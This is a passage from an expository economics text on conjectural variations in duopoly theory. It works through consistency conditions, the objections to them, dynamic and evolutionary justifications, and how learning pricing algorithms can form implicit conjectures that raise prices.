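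Menezes and Quiggin prove that this agreement holds for linear demand and quadratic costs in general. They also show a second way to reach a single answer, in which the firms first see the state of demand and then each set the height of a straight-line schedule whose slope is fixed in advance. For any fixed slope there is one equilibrium. As demand varies, the equilibria trace out a line, which usually has a different slope from the firms' schedules.

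In the running example, schedules with a slope of 0, as in Cournot's model, trace out a line with a slope of 1. A slope of 1 then leads to 1.2, and 1.2 leads to 1.23. These four slopes correspond to conjectured slopes of 0, -1/3, -3/8 and -8/21, the same sequence that comes from revising conjectures. The schedule slopes converge to 1.236, where the traced line and the schedules coincide. At that point neither firm would gain from announcing its schedule before the other, because the announcement wouldn't change the rival's best schedule.

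Turnbull (1983) modelled the same economy as Klemperer and Meyer (1989) and found a unique equilibrium in straight-line schedules, but these did not pass through the origin, as Klemperer and Meyer's did. *Resolving the friction between Turnbull's (1983) and Klemperer-Meyer's (1989) Nash equilibria* (2026) traces the difference to a mathematical error in Turnbull's paper. With the error corrected, both models give the same line.

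Uncertain demand makes the equilibrium unique only if the shocks can be large enough. If demand in the running example could vary only within narrow limits, prices would never reach the levels at which curved schedules close to 1.236p fail, so those schedules would be equilibria too.

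## Is it rational to expect a reply when both players move at once?

Two firms that produce 6.63 units each are right about each other's output and about the slope of each other's reaction function. Many game theorists still regard the equilibrium as irrational, because in a simultaneous game neither firm gets a chance to react. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each firm chooses its output once, without seeing the other's choice.
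2. Firm 2's output can therefore depend on what firm 2 expects firm 1 to produce, but not on what firm 1 does produce.
3. If firm 1 departs from its expected output, firm 2's output stays where it is, so the correct conjectured slope is zero.
4. When both slopes are zero, each firm plays its best response to the other's output. A Nash equilibrium is therefore the only equilibrium in which both firms are right about what would follow a deviation.

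Rasmusen makes the same point, and adds that conjectural variation is "rather hazy" about what happens in a simultaneous game.

At the CCVE, firm 1 would gain by cutting its output to 5.79 if firm 2 kept its output unchanged. It holds back only because it expects firm 2 to respond by raising output to 6.96, and that reason disappears once it realises that firm 2 can't see the cut. Firm 2 can reason in the same way. If both cut to 5.79, each earns about 27.6, but each then prefers 6.07, and further corrections bring them to the Nash output of 6.

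Bresnahan's condition doesn't answer this objection, because a reaction function gives the output firm 2 would choose if it saw or expected a different output from firm 1. Firm 1 needs to know what happens if it changes its output without firm 2 seeing or expecting the change. Rasmusen even calls the firms' beliefs inconsistent whenever both conjectured slopes are negative, although Bresnahan's condition requires two slopes of -0.382.

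### Who moves away from the equilibrium?

Suppose firm 2 could see firm 1's output, and saw 8 units instead of 6.63. According to its reaction function, firm 2 would cut its own output to 6.11, as firm 1 would predict. But 6.11 is firm 2's best choice only if it believes that firm 1 will keep producing 8 when firm 2 produces 6.11. Firm 1's reaction function gives 6.83 for that output. If firm 2 took this into account, it would expect firm 1 to reduce its output, and firm 2's best output would still be 6.63. So firm 2 makes the predicted reply only if it misjudges firm 1, or if something has changed firm 1's reaction function.

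Laitner (1980), in *"Rational" Duopoly Equilibria*, had already concluded that only one firm in a static model can have accurate expectations about its rival's reactions. If one firm correctly anticipates its rival's reactions, the rival can't be basing them on equally rational calculations. Even when only one firm's expectations are accurate, many pairs of outputs qualify as equilibria. In a 1934 passage that Hollway quotes, Stackelberg made the related point that if each duopolist treats the other's output as a function of its own, the two functions "cannot exist simultaneously".

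In Bresnahan's paper, published a year after Laitner's, both firms conjecture accurate slopes, which is possible because the paper requires less of them. The slope each firm conjectures must match the slope of the other's reaction function, but firm 2 doesn't need a sensible explanation for why firm 1 is at 8.

In *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, Makowski (1987) criticises a similar gap, arguing that "rational" and "reasonable" conjectures depend on an invisible "deus ex machina" that doesn't optimise, and are therefore unsuitable for understanding competition among firms that do. In the running example, some outside force would have to put firm 1 at 8 and hold it there while firm 2 worked out its reply, since firm 1 doesn't want to produce 8.

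Makowski also rejects a widely repeated claim that Bertrand conjectures are locally rational. A firm with a Bertrand conjecture expects its rival to hold its price. When the goods are identical, this amounts to expecting the rival to offset every change in output, a slope of -1. The earlier duopoly without production costs shows why such a reply may not be rational. When firm 1 cut its output from 12 units to 10, firm 2 expanded to 14, which returned the price to zero. If firm 1 had stayed at 10, firm 2 would have earned 12 by keeping its output unchanged and 24.5 by cutting it to 7. Firm 1's conjecture is correct only because firm 2 gives up profit it could have earned.

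### Daughety's regress and the return to Cournot

Daughety (1985), in *Reconsidering Cournot*, objected instead that "none of the models using a conjectural variation explains how it is formed". Daughety models a duopoly as an infinite regress, in which each firm's decision depends on its view of the other's decision, which depends on the other's view of the first, and so on. Daughety derives the conjectural variation from this model instead of assuming it, finds that the Cournot equilibrium is consistent, and extends the result to any number of firms.

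A simplified regress for the running example shows how this can happen. Firm 1 produces 8 minus a third of the output it expects from firm 2. It works out that expectation by applying the same rule to what firm 2 expects from firm 1, and so on down to some arbitrary guess. With five layers of reasoning, a guess of 0 leads to an output of 6.02, and a guess of 12 leads to 5.98. Each further layer cuts the guess's influence to a third of what it was. With infinitely many layers, the guess has no influence and both firms produce 6. Neither firm's output then varies with anything the other might do, so a conjectured slope of zero is correct.

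Daughety blames the apparent conflict between Cournot and consistency on a "compounding problem" in the earlier models. This appears to refer to how those models build replies on replies. In the running example, allowing for replies to replies changes the slope from -1/3 to -0.382, although neither firm has moved.

The regress is essential to the result. Daughety (2019), in *Cournot Competition*, summarises it as a requirement that each firm's conjectural variation equal the actual slope of the best-response function. Applying that requirement to the ordinary best-response function in the example would give a slope of -1/3 and an output of 6.55 per firm, not 6.

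Lindh (1992), in *The inconsistency of consistent conjectures: Coming back to Cournot*, also argues for a return to Cournot. In the running example, Bernheim's rationalizability also gives the Cournot outcome, since it eliminates every output except 6. Müller and Normann (2005), in *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability*, judge that attempts to derive conjectures from rationality alone had failed, and repeat Makowski's description of conjectures as "a-rational".

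Hollway thinks it is illegitimate even to ask when Cournot is consistent, because Cournot's firms conjecture no reaction. That seems hasty, since expecting no reaction is still a belief about the rival, and in a one-shot game that belief is correct.

### A static picture of a dynamic process

Defenders of conjectural variations mostly accept that nobody replies in a one-shot game, but they deny that the model describes such a game. Martin Perry, who worked on the consistency condition in 1982, defended the static model as a stand-in for a process in which firms adjust to each other. Sabourian later called it a "short cut" to the outcomes of more complicated dynamic games. Müller and Normann object that this justifies only the outputs the model predicts. Two firms in a repeated game might produce those outputs without holding the conjectures the model assumes.

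The defence also does not determine the slope. If r summarises how firms respond over months or years, it will depend on how quickly they notice changes and how much they care about later profits. Neither factor appears in Bresnahan's condition, which uses only the demand and cost functions of a single period. Accepting conjectural variations as a summary of dynamics therefore gives no reason to expect a slope of -0.382.

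Laitner described a process that would give firms time to reply. Shortly before a period begins, both firms simultaneously announce their planned outputs. They then announce corrections in the same way until neither wants to make another. If firm 1 lowered its planned output to 5.79, firm 2 would hear of it and could respond before production started. This works only if firms must produce what they finally announce. If a firm can announce 6.63 and then produce something else, its production decision is again a simultaneous move, and the original objection applies again.

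Hollway calls the missing reaction functions a "logical flaw" in the theory but still offers a fuller defence. He treats the game as having two phases. In the first, static phase, each firm chooses its best output given its conjecture. The second is his own test of consistency, which compares conjectures with how outputs move together after a change in demand or costs. Firms have to be right in both phases, so Hollway considers the concept more demanding than Cournot's.

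For identical firms with no new entrants, however, Hollway finds that the only conjecture that can pass his test is the one that produces the monopoly outcome, not Bresnahan's equilibrium. In the running example, suppose demand rises so that the price is 13 - 0.5(x1 + x2). Since the firms are identical, their outputs rise by the same amount whatever slope they both conjecture, so each sees the other match its increase. Only a conjectured slope of 1 fits, and it gives the cartel output of 4.8 units each before demand rises and 5.2 after. Bresnahan's condition gives 6.63 units each before the rise.

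A change that affects only one firm supports Bresnahan's slope instead. Suppose both firms conjecture -0.382 and firm 1's cost per unit falls by 1. If firm 2 learns of this and adjusts along its reaction function, firm 1's output rises from 6.63 to 7.53 and firm 2's falls to 6.29, so firm 2 cuts 0.382 units for each unit firm 1 adds. The slope that looks consistent therefore depends on the kind of shock the firms have experienced.

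Firm 1 cannot learn from either history what would happen if it expanded while demand and costs stayed the same. After years of shared demand shocks, two firms each producing 4.8 might sincerely believe that each matches the other's output, yet firm 1 could still gain by secretly raising its output to 6.4. Hollway argues that a kind of Nash discipline keeps firms from changing their conjectures, because if the other firms conjecture collusively, a firm that wants a consistent conjecture must do so too. But the firms in his model want profits and place no value on consistency itself.

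He is more convincing when he points out that Cournot's account also has trouble with dynamics. He quotes William Fellner, who complained in 1949 that Cournot's duopolists end up "right" for the wrong reasons. A firm that has watched its rival respond month after month has no good reason to expect no response next month.

### Committing to a reaction in advance

A firm can also reply without seeing anything if it has committed to a rule. Suppose firm 2 commits to selling 1.236 units for each unit of price, so that it sells 6.63 units when the price is 5.37. If firm 1 then cuts its output to 5.79, the price rises to 5.63 and firm 2 sells 6.96 units without changing its strategy, which is the rule itself. This is the reply that firm 1 conjectured at the CCVE, and the cut lowers firm 1's profit, as it expected.

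Menezes and Quiggin use this idea to turn conjectural variations into a Nash equilibrium of another game. It is the game described earlier, in which each firm sets only the height of a straight-line supply schedule. Suppose the rival's schedule has slope β and buyers want b fewer units for each unit increase in price. If firm 1 sells one more unit, the price must fall by 1/(b + β) for the market to clear, and the rival then sells β/(b + β) fewer units. Firm 1 therefore faces a reply with slope

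r = -β/(b + β).

In the running example b is 2, which gives the following equilibria when both firms use the same slope.

| Slope of each firm's schedule | What each firm commits to | Reply per unit the other adds | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | Selling less when the price is higher | 1 | 4.8 |
| 0 | A fixed quantity | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | One more unit per unit of price | -0.333 | 6.55 |
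| 1.236 | 1.236 more units per unit of price | -0.382 | 6.63 |
| Infinite | A fixed price | -1 | 8 |

Menezes and Quiggin work with schedules that slope upwards, which cover conjectured slopes between -1 and 0. The first row applies their formula to a more unusual commitment, in which firm 2 promises to sell a quantity equal to 12 minus the price. If firm 1 cuts its output, the price rises and firm 2 cuts its output too, so firm 1's best output is the cartel's 4.8.

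This recasting shows that the no-reply objection assumes each firm's strategy is an output. In a Nash equilibrium, the rival's strategy stays fixed when a firm deviates, but its output stays fixed only if output is its strategy. A rival that has committed to a price must let its output change. The correct expected reply in a simultaneous game is therefore zero in strategies, but may be anything from -1 to 0 in outputs with the schedules that Menezes and Quiggin consider. They add that the relevant strategy is the one a firm's competitors believe it will hold constant, which may differ from how the firm thinks of its own decision.

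Each firm must still be unable to abandon its rule, because if firm 2 learned that firm 1 had irrevocably produced 5.79 units, it would rather sell 6.07 units than the 6.96 its schedule requires. The fixed slope of the schedules also takes the place of the conjecture, so explaining r now means explaining why firms offer schedules with that slope. If firms can choose any schedules and know demand exactly, the game again has the multiple equilibria that Klemperer and Meyer found.

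Writing the conjectures into the rules of a game would explain even less. Calderone and colleagues note that, once the conjectures are given, a CCVE is a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which the actions open to a player can be restricted. Their constraint requires a player's action to agree with what both conjectures imply about it. In the running example, only an output of 6.63 meets this constraint, so neither firm has an alternative to consider, and the equilibrium doesn't explain why they chose that output.

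Some markets come close to the game with schedules. Menezes and Quiggin suggest reading Green and Newbery's 1992 simulations of the British electricity spot market as the predictions of a consistent-conjectures model. Wolfram found in 1999 that actual markups were lower than in the simulations, which on this reading is evidence against the consistent slope. One explanation Wolfram proposed was that the generators kept prices down to deter new competitors. Online sellers can also commit to a response by programming their prices to follow a rival's. Light and Wang cite Brown and MacKay (2023), who show that such pricing rules can lead to the outcomes of conjectural variations models.

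### Which objections survive outside the one-shot game?

The no-reply objection is decisive when two firms each choose a quantity once, in secret. Daughety's regress strengthens it, because firms that reason about each other without limit arrive at Cournot's outputs without needing to assume a reply. A CCVE of such a game can describe firms that are mistaken about the rules or follow a habit learned elsewhere, but not firms that understand their situation.

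Neither argument applies once firms can see and respond to each other's moves, or have committed to responding automatically. A firm would then often be wrong to expect its rival's output to stay the same. Calderone and colleagues defend the concept on this ground. They consider it useful for dynamic settings and for boundedly rational players, who respond repeatedly to a model of their opponent, but not as an account of a single perfectly rational choice.

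The other two objections are harder to answer by adding time to the model. Laitner used a dynamic model and still found too many solutions, so letting firms reply doesn't by itself determine a single slope. The static consistency condition also doesn't specify what makes a firm change its output, when its rival finds out, or why the predicted reply is then in the rival's interest, and Makowski's objection about an outside force remains until a model specifies all three.

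## Can repeated play or evolution make conjectures consistent?

Firms that compete repeatedly can respond to each other, so theorists have tried to derive conjectures from models of how firms behave over time. Such a model might show that firms settle at the outputs of some CVE. Almost any outputs are a CVE for some conjectured slope, so this result is informative only if the model also determines the slope. The slope may still be inconsistent, as it is in several models that produce a CVE. *Theory of Conjectural Variations* (Figuières, Jean-Marie and colleagues, 2004) covers dynamic models and consistency in separate chapters.

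### Firms that pay to change their output

In *A Dynamic Theory of Conjectural Variations*, Dockner (1991) studies two firms that choose at every moment how fast to raise or lower their outputs. Faster changes cost more, for example when a firm has to enlarge its plant. Each firm maximizes the sum of its future profits, discounted at a rate i.

If each firm commits at the start to a complete schedule of future outputs, the two eventually settle at the Cournot outputs. If each instead follows a rule that bases its next change on both firms' current outputs, firm 1 has to allow for the effect of its own output on firm 2's. Dockner proves that wherever such firms settle, their outputs form a CVE. Its slope is

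r = g/(i + h),

where g is the change in firm 2's rate of expansion when firm 1 produces one more unit, and h is how much that rate falls when firm 2 itself produces one more unit.

With linear demand and quadratic costs, g is negative because firm 2 cuts back when firm 1 expands. The slope lies between Bresnahan's consistent slope and zero, and approaches zero as the firms become very impatient or adjustment becomes very expensive. The firms in Dockner's model therefore reach a CVE that is not a CCVE.

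In the running example, Dockner's equations give a slope of about -0.18 if the firms hardly discount the future. Each firm then settles at 6.28 units, compared with 6 at the Nash equilibrium and 6.63 at the CCVE. These figures hold for any positive adjustment costs, however small. If the firms discount at 10 per cent a year, and changing output at a rate of one unit a year costs 25 a year, the slope is about -0.13 and each firm produces 6.20 units.

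The slope of -0.18 nevertheless accurately describes behaviour in the dynamic game. If firm 1 kept its output one unit higher for good and firm 2 stuck to its rule, firm 2 would eventually cut 0.18 units. It would cut a third of a unit if it believed the increase was permanent, but it expects firm 1 to drift back to 6.28, so a full adjustment isn't worth the cost. Bresnahan's condition instead compares the conjecture with the slope of the static reaction function, which describes what a firm would do if its rival's output changed permanently. For a firm with a conjecture of -0.18, that slope is -0.35. Dockner's rules are feedback strategies, which Jean-Marie and Tidball's dynamic version of consistency covers.

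The slope need not be negative in every such market. Jun and Vives (2004), in *Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly*, find that firms' incentives depend on whether a higher value of the variable that is costly to change helps or hurts the rival, and on whether the rival later responds in the same or the opposite direction. Extra output hurts the rival and leads it to produce less. A price increase helps the rival and may lead it to raise its own price, making competition milder.

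Firms can also respond to rivals whose output they never see. Dockner describes a two-period model that Michael Riordan published in 1985, in which firms know only past prices and use them to judge demand. If firm 1 raises its output, the price falls, and firm 2 concludes that demand is weak and produces less in the next period. Firm 1 thus has reason to expect a negative response, although firm 2 has mistaken the cause of the lower price.

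### Threats and surprises

In *Conjectural variations as a reduced form* (Cabral, 1995), firms choose quantities repeatedly, and rivals punish a firm that deviates by holding it to the lowest profit they can (a minimax punishment). According to Müller and Normann, each discount factor (the weight firms put on next period's profit relative to this period's) has a matching conjectured slope. In any oligopoly with a linear structure, a CVE with that slope gives the same outputs as the firms' best equilibrium in the repeated game.

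The earlier duopoly without production costs shows how the match works. Suppose that if either firm departs from the agreed output, both produce 24 units in every later period. The price is then zero, and neither firm can earn anything by changing its output alone, so the threat is credible. Let δ be the discount factor. A firm keeps to the agreement if

profit from keeping to it ≥ (1 - δ) × profit from the best departure.

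The lowest output that satisfies this condition is the CVE output for a slope of

r = 2√δ/(1 - √δ),

until r reaches 1 and the firms produce the cartel output. That happens when δ is only 1/9. If δ is 0.04, the slope is 0.5, and each firm produces 6.86 units and earns 35.3. A firm could earn 36.7 by departing, but only once. The formula doesn't contain the height or steepness of the demand curve, so an economist could use the same slope after demand changed.

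These slopes run from 0 to 1, while the consistent slope in this market is -1. They don't describe the replies in the repeated game either. A slope of 0.5 implies that a firm that adds one unit expects its rival to add half a unit, but the rival would add about 17 units, however small the departure. Cabral's result justifies the outputs of a CVE, but it treats the conjectures only as a convenient way to get those outputs, not as a description of how rivals respond.

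James Friedman and Claudio Mezzetti take conjectures more literally in a model published in 2002. According to the summary in Thijssen's *Evolution of Conjectures in Cournot Oligopoly* (2003), firms set prices for similar but not identical goods. Each firm maximizes its profit over an infinite future, given its conjecture about how other prices will respond, and revises the conjecture if prices move substantially more than it predicted. Under certain conditions the Nash equilibrium is always stable, but more cooperative outcomes can be stable too, and firms can sustain more cooperation when their goods are closer substitutes. In the limit of perfect substitutes, they cooperate fully.

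In the price-setting market used earlier, a conjectured slope of 0 gives the Nash price and a slope of 1 gives the cartel price. The consistent slope is 0.27, but Friedman and Mezzetti's revision rule gives no particular reason to expect firms to reach it. Once prices stop moving, firms see nothing that contradicts their conjectures, so a wrong slope can persist.

### Conjectures as strategies

Consistent slopes do emerge when a different process determines the conjectures. Suppose each firm first adopts a conjectured slope, and the two firms then produce the resulting CVE outputs. The question is which slope gives firm 1 the highest profit, given firm 2's slope.

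Firm 1's slope affects only its own reaction function. Firm 2's reaction function depends on r2, which hasn't changed, so the new outcome must still lie on it. By varying r1, firm 1 slides the outcome along firm 2's reaction function, and it does best at the point where its profit stops rising:

∂u1/∂x1 + (slope of firm 2's reaction function) · ∂u1/∂x2 = 0.

Firm 1 chooses its output by the first-order condition for its conjecture, so the same outputs also satisfy

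∂u1/∂x1 + r1 · ∂u1/∂x2 = 0.

Both equations can hold only if r1 equals the slope of firm 2's reaction function, unless firm 2's output has no effect on firm 1's profit. Firm 1's most profitable conjecture is therefore the correct one, whatever firm 2 conjectures. In a Nash equilibrium of this game in conjectures, both firms hold their most profitable conjectures, so both conjectures are correct and the equilibrium is a CCVE of the original game.

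If firm 2 in the running example has a slope of zero, firm 1's most profitable slope is -1/3, which gives it the profit of a Stackelberg leader. If the firms then take turns adopting the most profitable slope against the other's, the slopes follow the same sequence as when the firms corrected their conjectures, even though each firm now changes its slope to raise its profit rather than to be accurate.

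The table shows what happens when firm 2 holds the consistent slope and firm 1 holds something else.

| Firm 1's slope | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.10 | 7.60 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
| 0 | 5.67 | 7.00 | 24.1 | 27.4 |
| -0.382 | 6.63 | 6.63 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| -1 | 9.17 | 5.67 | 21.0 | 17.9 |

Possajennikov (2015), in *Conjectural Variations in Aggregative Games*, notes that a correct conjecture could in principle hurt a player, because the other players adjust to it. In the derivation, firm 1's conjectured slope commits it to producing more or less, and the most profitable slope happens to match firm 2's actual response.

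### Selection in a large population

This result matters even if firms don't choose their conjectures deliberately. Dixon and Somma imagine many firms, each with a fixed conjecture, that meet in random pairs and compete as duopolists. Conjectures that earn more become more common. Less successful firms may copy successful ones or go bankrupt, or managers may carry their ideas from one firm to another. The firms never play the game in conjectures, which Dixon and Somma call "purely hypothetical" and use to work out where this process leads.

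When all firms hold the cartel conjecture of 1, each earns 28.8 per match. A newcomer with a conjecture of -0.25 produces 7.2 units against a cartel firm's 4.2 and earns 32.4, so more competitive conjectures spread. Once every firm has reached -0.382, each earns only 24.6, but a rare firm with any other conjecture would earn even less. This makes -0.382 what biologists call evolutionarily stable.

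In the running example one can follow the selection by hand:

1. If all slopes lie between -1 and 1, the best slope against any of them is between -0.5 and -0.25. A firm with a slope of 0 would earn more with -0.25 whatever its rival conjectured, and a firm with a slope of -1 would earn more with -0.5.
2. Once slopes outside that range have died out, the best slopes lie between -0.4 and -0.364.
3. Once those outside the new range have died out, the best slopes lie between -0.385 and -0.379.

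Dixon and Somma prove that evolution makes conjectures consistent under any process in which more profitable conjectures spread faster, provided that every conjecture is present at the start and the available slopes are close enough together. With widely spaced slopes, the result is less precise. For example, if firms could hold only conjectures that are multiples of 0.25, a population would be stable if everyone held -0.25 or if everyone held -0.5.

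The proof that the consistent conjecture is evolutionarily stable also requires marginal cost to rise with output. Without costs, the consistent slope is -1, and a firm that holds it drives the price to zero, so both it and its rival earn nothing. Firms with a slope of 0 also earn nothing against it, but they earn 32 each when they meet one another, so they become more common. Dixon and Somma correctly conclude that no conjecture is evolutionarily stable in this case. Müller and Normann say that evolution selects -1 here, but their proof requires two quantities to be positive, and both are zero in this case.

 

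Apart from that case, Müller and Normann extend the result to goods that are similar but not identical, and they allow a conjecture to be any number. They also point out that if evolution supports only the consistent slope, it does not support estimating the slope from data and treating it as a measure of how competitive an industry is. Each market structure should have one slope, and an estimate that differs from it needs another explanation.

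### How general is the result?

Possajennikov proves a version of this result for any number of identical players whose payoffs depend on their own action and on a total, such as industry output. When one player's conjecture changes, all the others adjust to it and to each other. The consistent conjecture correctly predicts the combined effect on the total. With three firms like those in the running example, a firm with the consistent conjecture expects industry output to rise by 0.41 units when it adds one unit, compared with 0.62 with two firms.

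According to the theorem, only consistent conjectures can be evolutionarily stable, given some conditions that rule out degenerate cases. A consistent conjecture may not be stable, since a conjecture with the lowest profit might also satisfy the first-order condition. Possajennikov shows that consistent conjectures are stable in oligopolies with linear demand and quadratic costs.

In *On the Consistency of Conjectural Variations*, Kalashnikov, Kalashnykova and Flores Muñiz (2023) study a version of the game in which firms need not be identical. Each firm's strategy is a conjecture about how far the price will fall when it produces more. Any Nash equilibrium in these conjectures is consistent if demand falls smoothly as the price rises, marginal costs increase with output, and every firm finds it worthwhile to produce. To show the reverse, that a consistent equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium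 in conjectures, Kalashnikov and colleagues also assume quadratic costs and a demand curve that is concave or whose slope changes only slowly. They hope to use the game in conjectures to define consistency in models of other subjects, such as financial markets and migration.

If a game has no consistent equilibrium, conjectures do not settle under selection. In the earlier example of two people who draw on a common stock, the best slope against a rival's slope of r is -1/(2 + r), which is below r for any r above -1. A population that starts at zero would move to -0.5, then -0.67, then -0.75 and so on towards -1, and people would leave less and less of the stock.

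### When rivals compare themselves with each other

In a large population, a firm's success depends on how its profit compares with profits across the population, most of which come from matches between other firms. The result changes if the same two firms always face each other and the less profitable one copies the other.

Suppose both firms start with the consistent slope and firm 1 switches to -1. Its profit drops from 24.6 to 21.0 (last row of the table), but firm 2's profit drops further, to 17.9. Firm 2 sees that its rival earns more and copies the rival's conjecture. Both firms then produce 8 units and earn 16. If one firm went back to the consistent slope, its profit would rise to 17.9, but its rival's would rise to 21.0, so the rival would have no reason to follow.

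Both firms sell at the same price, so when the price falls, two equally large firms lose the same amount and the gap between their profits doesn't change. A firm can therefore get ahead of its rival by expanding as long as the price exceeds its marginal cost. Possajennikov proves that when a finite group of players all take part in the same game, the only conjecture that can be evolutionarily stable is that one's own action leaves the total unchanged. In a duopoly, this conjecture has a slope of -1 and gives the competitive outcome. Müller and Normann had reached the same result for duopolies in 2007.

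Thijssen studies a fixed group of firms that behave even less rationally. Each firm usually picks the output that would maximize its next profit, given its conjecture and the other firms' latest outputs. Sometimes it copies the conjecture of whichever firm earned the most. Firms also occasionally make mistakes or experiment. As mistakes and experiments become rare, the market spends almost all its time near the competitive outcome if firms revise their conjectures much less often than their outputs.

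Thijssen also ran 200 simulations of a market with three firms, each lasting 150 periods. The competitive price was 15, the Cournot price 18 and the cartel price 22.5. All three outcomes occurred often, but the competitive outcome was the most frequent, and it was more common in the last 50 periods than in the first 50. In one run, the cartel price prevailed for the first half and the competitive price for the second. The simulated firms could hold only the competitive, Cournot or cartel conjecture, so the simulations could not show whether a consistent conjecture would survive. The theoretical analysis allows other conjectures, and imitation leads to the competitive outcome there too.

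Which result applies depends on whom firms learn from. A chain of petrol stations that compares its branches across hundreds of towns is closer to the population in Dixon and Somma's model, while two stations that watch each other across a road are closer to the market in Thijssen's.

### Conjectures have to last, and rivals have to respond

A conjecture can give a firm a strategic advantage only if its rival adjusts to it. Müller and Normann assume that firms know each other's conjectures whenever they meet. Possajennikov assumes that conjectures change much more slowly than actions, so the players reach a CVE before selection acts on their conjectures.

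Suppose instead that firms are matched once and cannot tell what their rival believes. In a population of Cournot firms, which produce 6 units and earn 27 each, a newcomer with a conjectured slope of -1/3 produces 6.75. Its rival stays at 6, so the newcomer earns 26.6 and dies out. If its rival could see its conjecture, it would earn 27.4. In a population with consistent conjectures, a firm with a slope of 0 would produce less and earn more than the others, because its rival would stay at 6.63. Selection under these conditions leads back to the Nash equilibrium because, as in any one-shot game, a firm cannot react to a difference it does not observe.

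The beliefs must also be hard to drop, because a firm that could secretly abandon its conjecture would gain in the same way. Dixon and Somma accept that the criticisms of consistent conjectures are valid for perfectly rational players. They offer selection as a separate foundation, to explain why a belief is common without claiming that a rational firm would have arrived at it.

### What "bounded rationality" means here

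In *Oligopoly with Price Inertia and Bounded Rationality*, Friedman describes full rationality, the usual assumption, as making optimal decisions in a world where calculation takes neither time nor resources. The firms in Dockner's model are rational in this sense. They look infinitely far ahead and know each other's rules, and they resemble firms with a fixed conjecture only because an economist can summarise their behaviour with one. The firms in Cabral's model likewise weigh all the future consequences of breaking an agreement.

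The other models relax full rationality in different ways.

| Model | What a firm calculates | What a firm takes for granted | How conjectures change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Mezzetti | Its best price over an infinite future | A simple conjecture about other prices | Firms revise them after large surprises |
| Thijssen | Its best output for the next period | Its conjecture and its rivals' latest outputs | Firms copy the most profitable firm in their market |
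| Dixon and Somma | Its best output, given its conjecture | The conjecture itself | More profitable ones become more common across many markets |

The firms in Müller and Normann's model and the players in Possajennikov's also act rationally given their conjectures. Their rationality is bounded only in that they never question those conjectures.

Calderone and colleagues recommend the CCVE for boundedly rational players, but short-sightedness alone doesn't lead to it. Thijssen's firms look only one period ahead and end up near the competitive outcome, while Friedman and Mezzetti's can remain at the Nash equilibrium. The recommendation is better supported for players who inherit or copy lasting habits of response, face many different opponents who adapt to those habits, and keep or lose the habits depending on how much they earn.

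## What happens when learning algorithms form the conjectures?

In the evolutionary models, firms inherit their conjectures or copy them from others. An online seller can instead use its own sales data to estimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price. Light and Wang show that when this estimate is biased in a particular way, the seller behaves as if it held a conjecture about its rivals, even if it doesn't know they exist. The slope of that conjecture depends on which prices the seller can see and on how the sellers time their price tests, and it matches the rivals' actual replies only by coincidence.

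### How a price test produces a conjecture

Each seller in the model sets prices in rounds. During a round, it charges slightly more or slightly less than its current price, roughly at random, and records its sales in each period, along with any rivals' prices it can see. At the end of the round, it fits a linear demand model to these data by least squares and calculates the price that would maximize revenue if that demand model were correct. It then moves its current price part or all of the way there and starts a new round. Over time, the rounds get longer and the variations around the current price get smaller.

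In the earlier price-setting example, each seller sells 10 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Suppose neither can see the other's price, and each switches between 3.90 and 4.10. If they switch independently, seller 2's price averages 4 whichever price seller 1 charges. Seller 1 sells an average of 6.2 units at its low price and 5.8 at its high price, so it correctly estimates that raising its price by one unit would reduce its sales by 2 units.

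Suppose the switches have a correlation of 0.5, so three quarters of the time both sellers are high or both are low. When seller 1 charges 4.10, seller 2 charges 4.05 on average, and when seller 1 charges 3.90, seller 2 averages 3.95. Seller 1's average sales are now 5.85 and 6.15, so it estimates that it loses only 1.5 sales per unit increase in price. Some of the customers it would otherwise have lost stayed because its rival tended to charge more at the same time. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because seller 2's price affects seller 1's sales and moves with seller 1's price but is missing from the regression.

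Seller 1's fitted demand is 12 - 1.5p1. Revenue on that line is highest at a price of 4, so seller 1 keeps its price there. It would also stay at 4 if it knew the true demand and expected seller 2 to match half of any price change. If seller 1 cut its price to 3.50 while seller 2 stayed at 4, it would earn 24.5 instead of 24, but it can't learn this from its data.

When sellers see no prices but their own, the slope that seller 1 acts on is

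r1 = Cov(Z1, Z2)/Var(Z1),

where Z1 and Z2 are the two sellers' test changes. If the tests are equally large, this is just the correlation between them. If seller 2's changes were twice as large as seller 1's, a correlation of 0.5 would give seller 1 a slope of 1 and seller 2 a slope of 0.25.

Sellers' tests can be correlated even if the sellers don't coordinate. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software can query and update prices, which encourages sellers to change them in batches at common times. Many sellers also use the same repricing services. Suppose two sellers share a service that makes each of them choose its high test price with probability 0.9 half the time and with probability 0.1 the other half. In either case, the two sellers choose independently. The correlation is then 0.64, and by the formula below both sellers in the example would end up charging about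 4.24.

### Where the prices settle

Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, the sellers' prices converge to a CVE whose conjectured slopes are those the bias produces. With two identical sellers and equally large tests, the price in the example is therefore 10/(3 - r), where r is the correlation.

| Correlation between the tests | Sales each seller expects to lose per unit of price | Long-run price | Revenue of each seller | Slope of each seller's reaction function |
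|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.268 | 1.73 | 3.66 | 23.2 | 0.268 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 24 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 0.333 |

A correlation of zero gives the Nash price, and a correlation of 1 gives the price that maximizes joint revenue, even though the sellers never communicate with or threaten each other. Convergence can be quick when the estimates are accurate. With a correlation of 0.5, sellers that start at the Nash price and move all the way to each new target set prices of 3.89, then 3.98, then 3.997.

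The main condition for convergence is that a seller's own price affects its sales strongly enough compared with its rivals' prices. In the example, this holds for any positive correlation below 1, but at exactly 1 convergence is no longer guaranteed. Sellers that started at 4 and 6 and always moved all the way to their targets would swap prices forever, though they would still converge to 5 if they moved only part of the way. Light and Wang also show that even when prices don't converge, each seller's price eventually moves in the direction that would raise its revenue if its implicit conjecture were right.

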